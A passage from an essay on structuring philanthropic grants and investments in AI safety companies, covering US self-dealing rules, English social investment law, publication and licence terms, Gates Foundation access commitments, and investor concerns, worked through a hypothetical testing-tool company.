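American self-dealing rules ban most transactions between a foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. According to the IRS, insiders include substantial donors, managers, their families, and any company in which they together hold more than 35% of the votes. If a substantial donor and her daughter owned 40% of the tool company, the foundation could not fund it.

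Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a transaction with a company is not indirect self-dealing solely because insiders own part of the company, provided they own 35% or less. A donor's small stake in a large AI company, such as Jaan Tallinn's in Anthropic, therefore doesn't by itself rule out a transaction, but a foundation still can't use its money to enrich the donor. The law allows benefits that are "incidental or tenuous". The IRS's *Private foundations* describes a ruling that a gift was not self-dealing even though the charity receiving it agreed to take a donor's name for 100 years.

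A rise in the value of a donor's shares is harder to excuse. If a donor owns 30% of the tool company and her foundation gives it the full £2.0m, she gains 30% of the £1.34m overpayment, or £0.40m on average. With a £0.66m grant, she gains nothing, so avoiding overpayment also reduces the legal risk.

Exponent Philanthropy's *Self-Dealing Issues for Private Foundations That Co-Invest With Disqualified Persons* raises the question of whether a foundation can invest alongside its own donors or managers. In the earlier deal with cheap shares, the investor gained £0.17m on average at the funder's expense. If that investor were the foundation's main donor, the foundation would be enriching an insider.

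A foundation can also create legal problems by changing the terms later. Giuliano (2025), in *Private Benefit, Indirect Self-Dealing, Correction, and Jeopardizing Investments*, advised an IRS official who was examining a foundation's unsecured loans to businesses. According to Ezel's summary of the memo, *Chief Counsel Advice 202504014*, a manager with an interest in the businesses cut the interest rate and extended the loans for nothing in return, and Giuliano considered that change itself an investment that endangered the foundation's purposes. The memo is only advice, but a foundation that gave up a return cap for nothing could face a similar objection.

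### English rules, and donors outside the rules

English law deals with the same problem more simply. The Charities Act 2011, as amended in 2016, lets most charities make a "social investment", which directly furthers the charity's purposes and earns a financial return. The return can be less than the sum invested, as long as the charity ends up better off than if it had spent all the money. Paying £2.0m and getting back £1.34m on average would qualify.

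Before investing, the trustees must consider whether they need advice and be satisfied that the investment is in the charity's interests, given both the charitable benefit and the return they expect. They must review the investment from time to time, and any private benefit must still be incidental.

An American foundation must show that profit was not a significant purpose, while English trustees are supposed to take the return into account, which makes a bad bargain harder to justify. Trustees who accepted 10% of the tool company when they could have had all of it would have to explain why the charity was better off. England has no equivalent of the American 10% tax, but trustees who act improperly may have to cover the charity's loss themselves.

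Many large donors avoid these rules by not giving through a charity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, for example, set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as a limited liability company, which can invest for profit as well as for charity. A person or company that pays directly doesn't have to meet the tests for programme-related investments or supervise spending as a foundation must, but normally gives up the tax deduction for a charitable gift. Outsiders also learn less about the terms. Some of the rules do apply to donor-advised funds. The charity that runs the fund must supervise a grant to a company, but it isn't subject to the tax on investments that endanger a foundation's purposes.

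For donors outside the rules, the contract is the main protection against paying for private profit.

### Publication and licences

A company could fulfill a promise to "publish the results" with a short paper that leaves out the useful parts. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) provides a better standard. It concerns charities that do research for companies, but a funder could copy its wording into a grant to a company. The researchers must disclose substantially all the information that would be useful to the interested public, and a patent alone is not enough. They can delay publication while the sponsor secures patents, but they can't keep the results secret for business reasons.

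For the testing tool, the contract should require the company to release the code, test data and instructions under a named open licence by a set date. Otherwise, the company could publish the code without the test data and sell the data, which users need to make the tool work.

Some safety results, such as a list of questions that reliably get models to give dangerous advice, could help attackers. The 1976 ruling rejects secrecy for business reasons but doesn't cover secrecy to prevent harm. The contract could let an independent reviewer decide what to withhold, since a company making that decision could call its commercial secrets dangerous.

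The UK AI Security Institute tells applicants to the Alignment Project that any restrictions on publication depend on the project and the source of the money, and that projects with venture capital may have to consider commercial information. Publication is therefore least certain when investors expect a profit, so that is when a safety funder most needs a written promise to publish.

The project does ask for a licence to recipients' work, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as a "non-exclusive, irrecoverable and royalty-free, sub-licensable, worldwide license". "Irrecoverable" is presumably a mistake for "irrevocable", meaning that the recipient can't cancel the licence. "Non-exclusive" means the recipient can also license the work to others, and "sub-licensable" means the project can pass its rights on. If the tool company stopped offering its tool, the project could give regulators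 permission to use it.

A funder can't use the licence without the code, so it should also have a copy or arrange for an independent agent to keep one. The licence covers only work developed with the grant, so the company could keep a later version closed if it paid for that version itself. The agreement should also say who holds the licence, because if the AI companies that help fund the Alignment Project were included, some of the private benefit would go to them.

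### Access for researchers and limits on use

When a grant pays for work inside an AI developer, outside researchers may need to use the developer's models to check the results. The contract should specify which models they can use, for how long and at what cost, and allow them to publish without the company's approval. It should also name someone other than the company to choose the researchers, because the company would probably choose lenient ones.

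A safety funder may also want to stop the company from using the work to build more capable AI. For example, a method for detecting mistakes can help a developer train a better product. The contract could ban spending the grant on such training, and an auditor could check the spending. But the company's engineers would still keep what they learned, and a ban on every use that improves a model would also rule out making it safer.

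Such limits also conflict with open release. A standard open-source licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, including training a rival model, so the funder has to choose between wide use and control. A ban on capability research would make little sense for the testing tool, because the purpose of that grant is wide use, but it suits work that is too dangerous to publish anyway.

### The Gates Foundation's commitments

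The Gates Foundation has used terms like these for years when it funds drug and vaccine companies. Its "global access" commitments require a company to promptly and widely share the knowledge it gains, and to make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people who need them most, mainly in developing countries. The company can usually sell the same products elsewhere for a profit.

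These commitments go further than the Alignment Project's licence, which lets the funders use the work, because a Gates agreement obliges the company to supply other people. An AI safety funder could require the tool company to provide the tool and its updates free to regulators, academics and small developers, while letting it charge large developers. If those charges raised the tool's private value from £1.34m to £1.8m, the funding gap would fall from £0.66m to £0.2m.

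When the Gates Foundation buys shares, it usually also gets a right to withdraw. If the company breaks its charitable commitments, it has to buy back the shares or find another buyer, often at the original price or the market value, whichever is higher. This protects the foundation's money but may not protect public access. Suppose a funder holds half of the testing tool company and the tool is set to earn £3m, but closing it to non-paying users would raise that to £8.9m. The company would have to pay the funder £4.45m for its shares, but the other owners would keep £4.45m instead of £1.5m, so they would gain £2.95m by breaking the commitment.

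A right to release the code would deter them better. Few customers would pay for the closed version if the funder could publish a free one the next day.

Access terms also cover only the products they name. In 2019 the Gates Foundation invested $55m in the German company BioNTech, mainly for work on HIV and tuberculosis. A year later BioNTech had a COVID-19 vaccine, which the foundation had not set out to fund. A safety funder faces the same risk if the tool company uses what it learned to build a second product. The contract could extend the access terms to products that rely substantially on the funded work, but the two sides would have to agree on what "substantially" means.

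### After new investors arrive or the company is sold

A funder's share of the votes shrinks as the company issues new shares, but its contractual rights don't change. According to ImpactAlpha, the lawyer Susan Mac Cormac thinks investors with a social purpose need a voice on the board and a "mission-lock" that survives dilution, growth and a sale. The foundations that bought Anthropic shares had no such rights. A funder of a new company can ask for a special share with a veto over a few named decisions, such as closing the tool. The veto stays the same however many ordinary shares the company issues.

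If a buyer acquires the company's shares, the company's contracts continue. But if it buys only the code, or hires the staff and licenses the technology, the duty to keep the tool open may stay with a company that has no engineers left. The agreement should therefore ban any transfer of the code unless the new owner accepts the same duties.

A funder that sues over a broken promise often recovers little. Courts normally award money for financial loss, and a funder that never expected a profit has little loss to prove. The company may also have no money, and the law in many countries stops a failing company from buying back its shares. Terms that work without a lawsuit are better, such as a licence that takes effect automatically if the company withdraws the tool.

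The funder may also lose interest, or it may have sold its shares and prefer not to quarrel with a company it still works with. Under English law, a contract can give named outsiders the right to enforce it, so the agreement could give that right to a university or regulator that uses the tool. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring had power over it because a charity controlled the company. They would have much less power over an ordinary company that had once received a grant.

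### Do these terms drive investors away?

Investors dislike these terms because they can't predict what the terms will cost. A duty to keep a product free could rule out the most profitable way of selling it, and a veto could block a sale. A buyer's lawyers may spend weeks on a clause that turns out not to matter. If enough investors refuse to invest, the company can't finish the tool and the public doesn't benefit.

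Access terms don't always put investors off. BioNTech listed on Nasdaq the month after the Gates Foundation invested, and CureVac, another German vaccine company with Gates money and similar commitments, listed in 2020. But those companies had promised low prices mainly in countries where they expected little profit. Promising a free testing tool costs investors more, because the regulators and developers who would use it might otherwise have paid for it.

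Funders can reply that without the terms, a charity may be funding private profit. Restricting the testing tool to paying users, for example, would raise its average value to £2.4m, more than the £2.0m it costs to build. A company indifferent to risk would therefore build the closed version without charitable funding. The £0.66m grant pays for the tool to be open, so if the company can close it later, the charity may have paid for something the market would have supplied.

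That argument doesn't justify every term. If an investor values the company £0.1m lower because of a veto over its sale, the funding gap rises to £0.76m, and the funder should ask whether the veto is worth the extra £0.1m. A licence to release the code might protect the public just as well and leave the owners free to sell to anyone.
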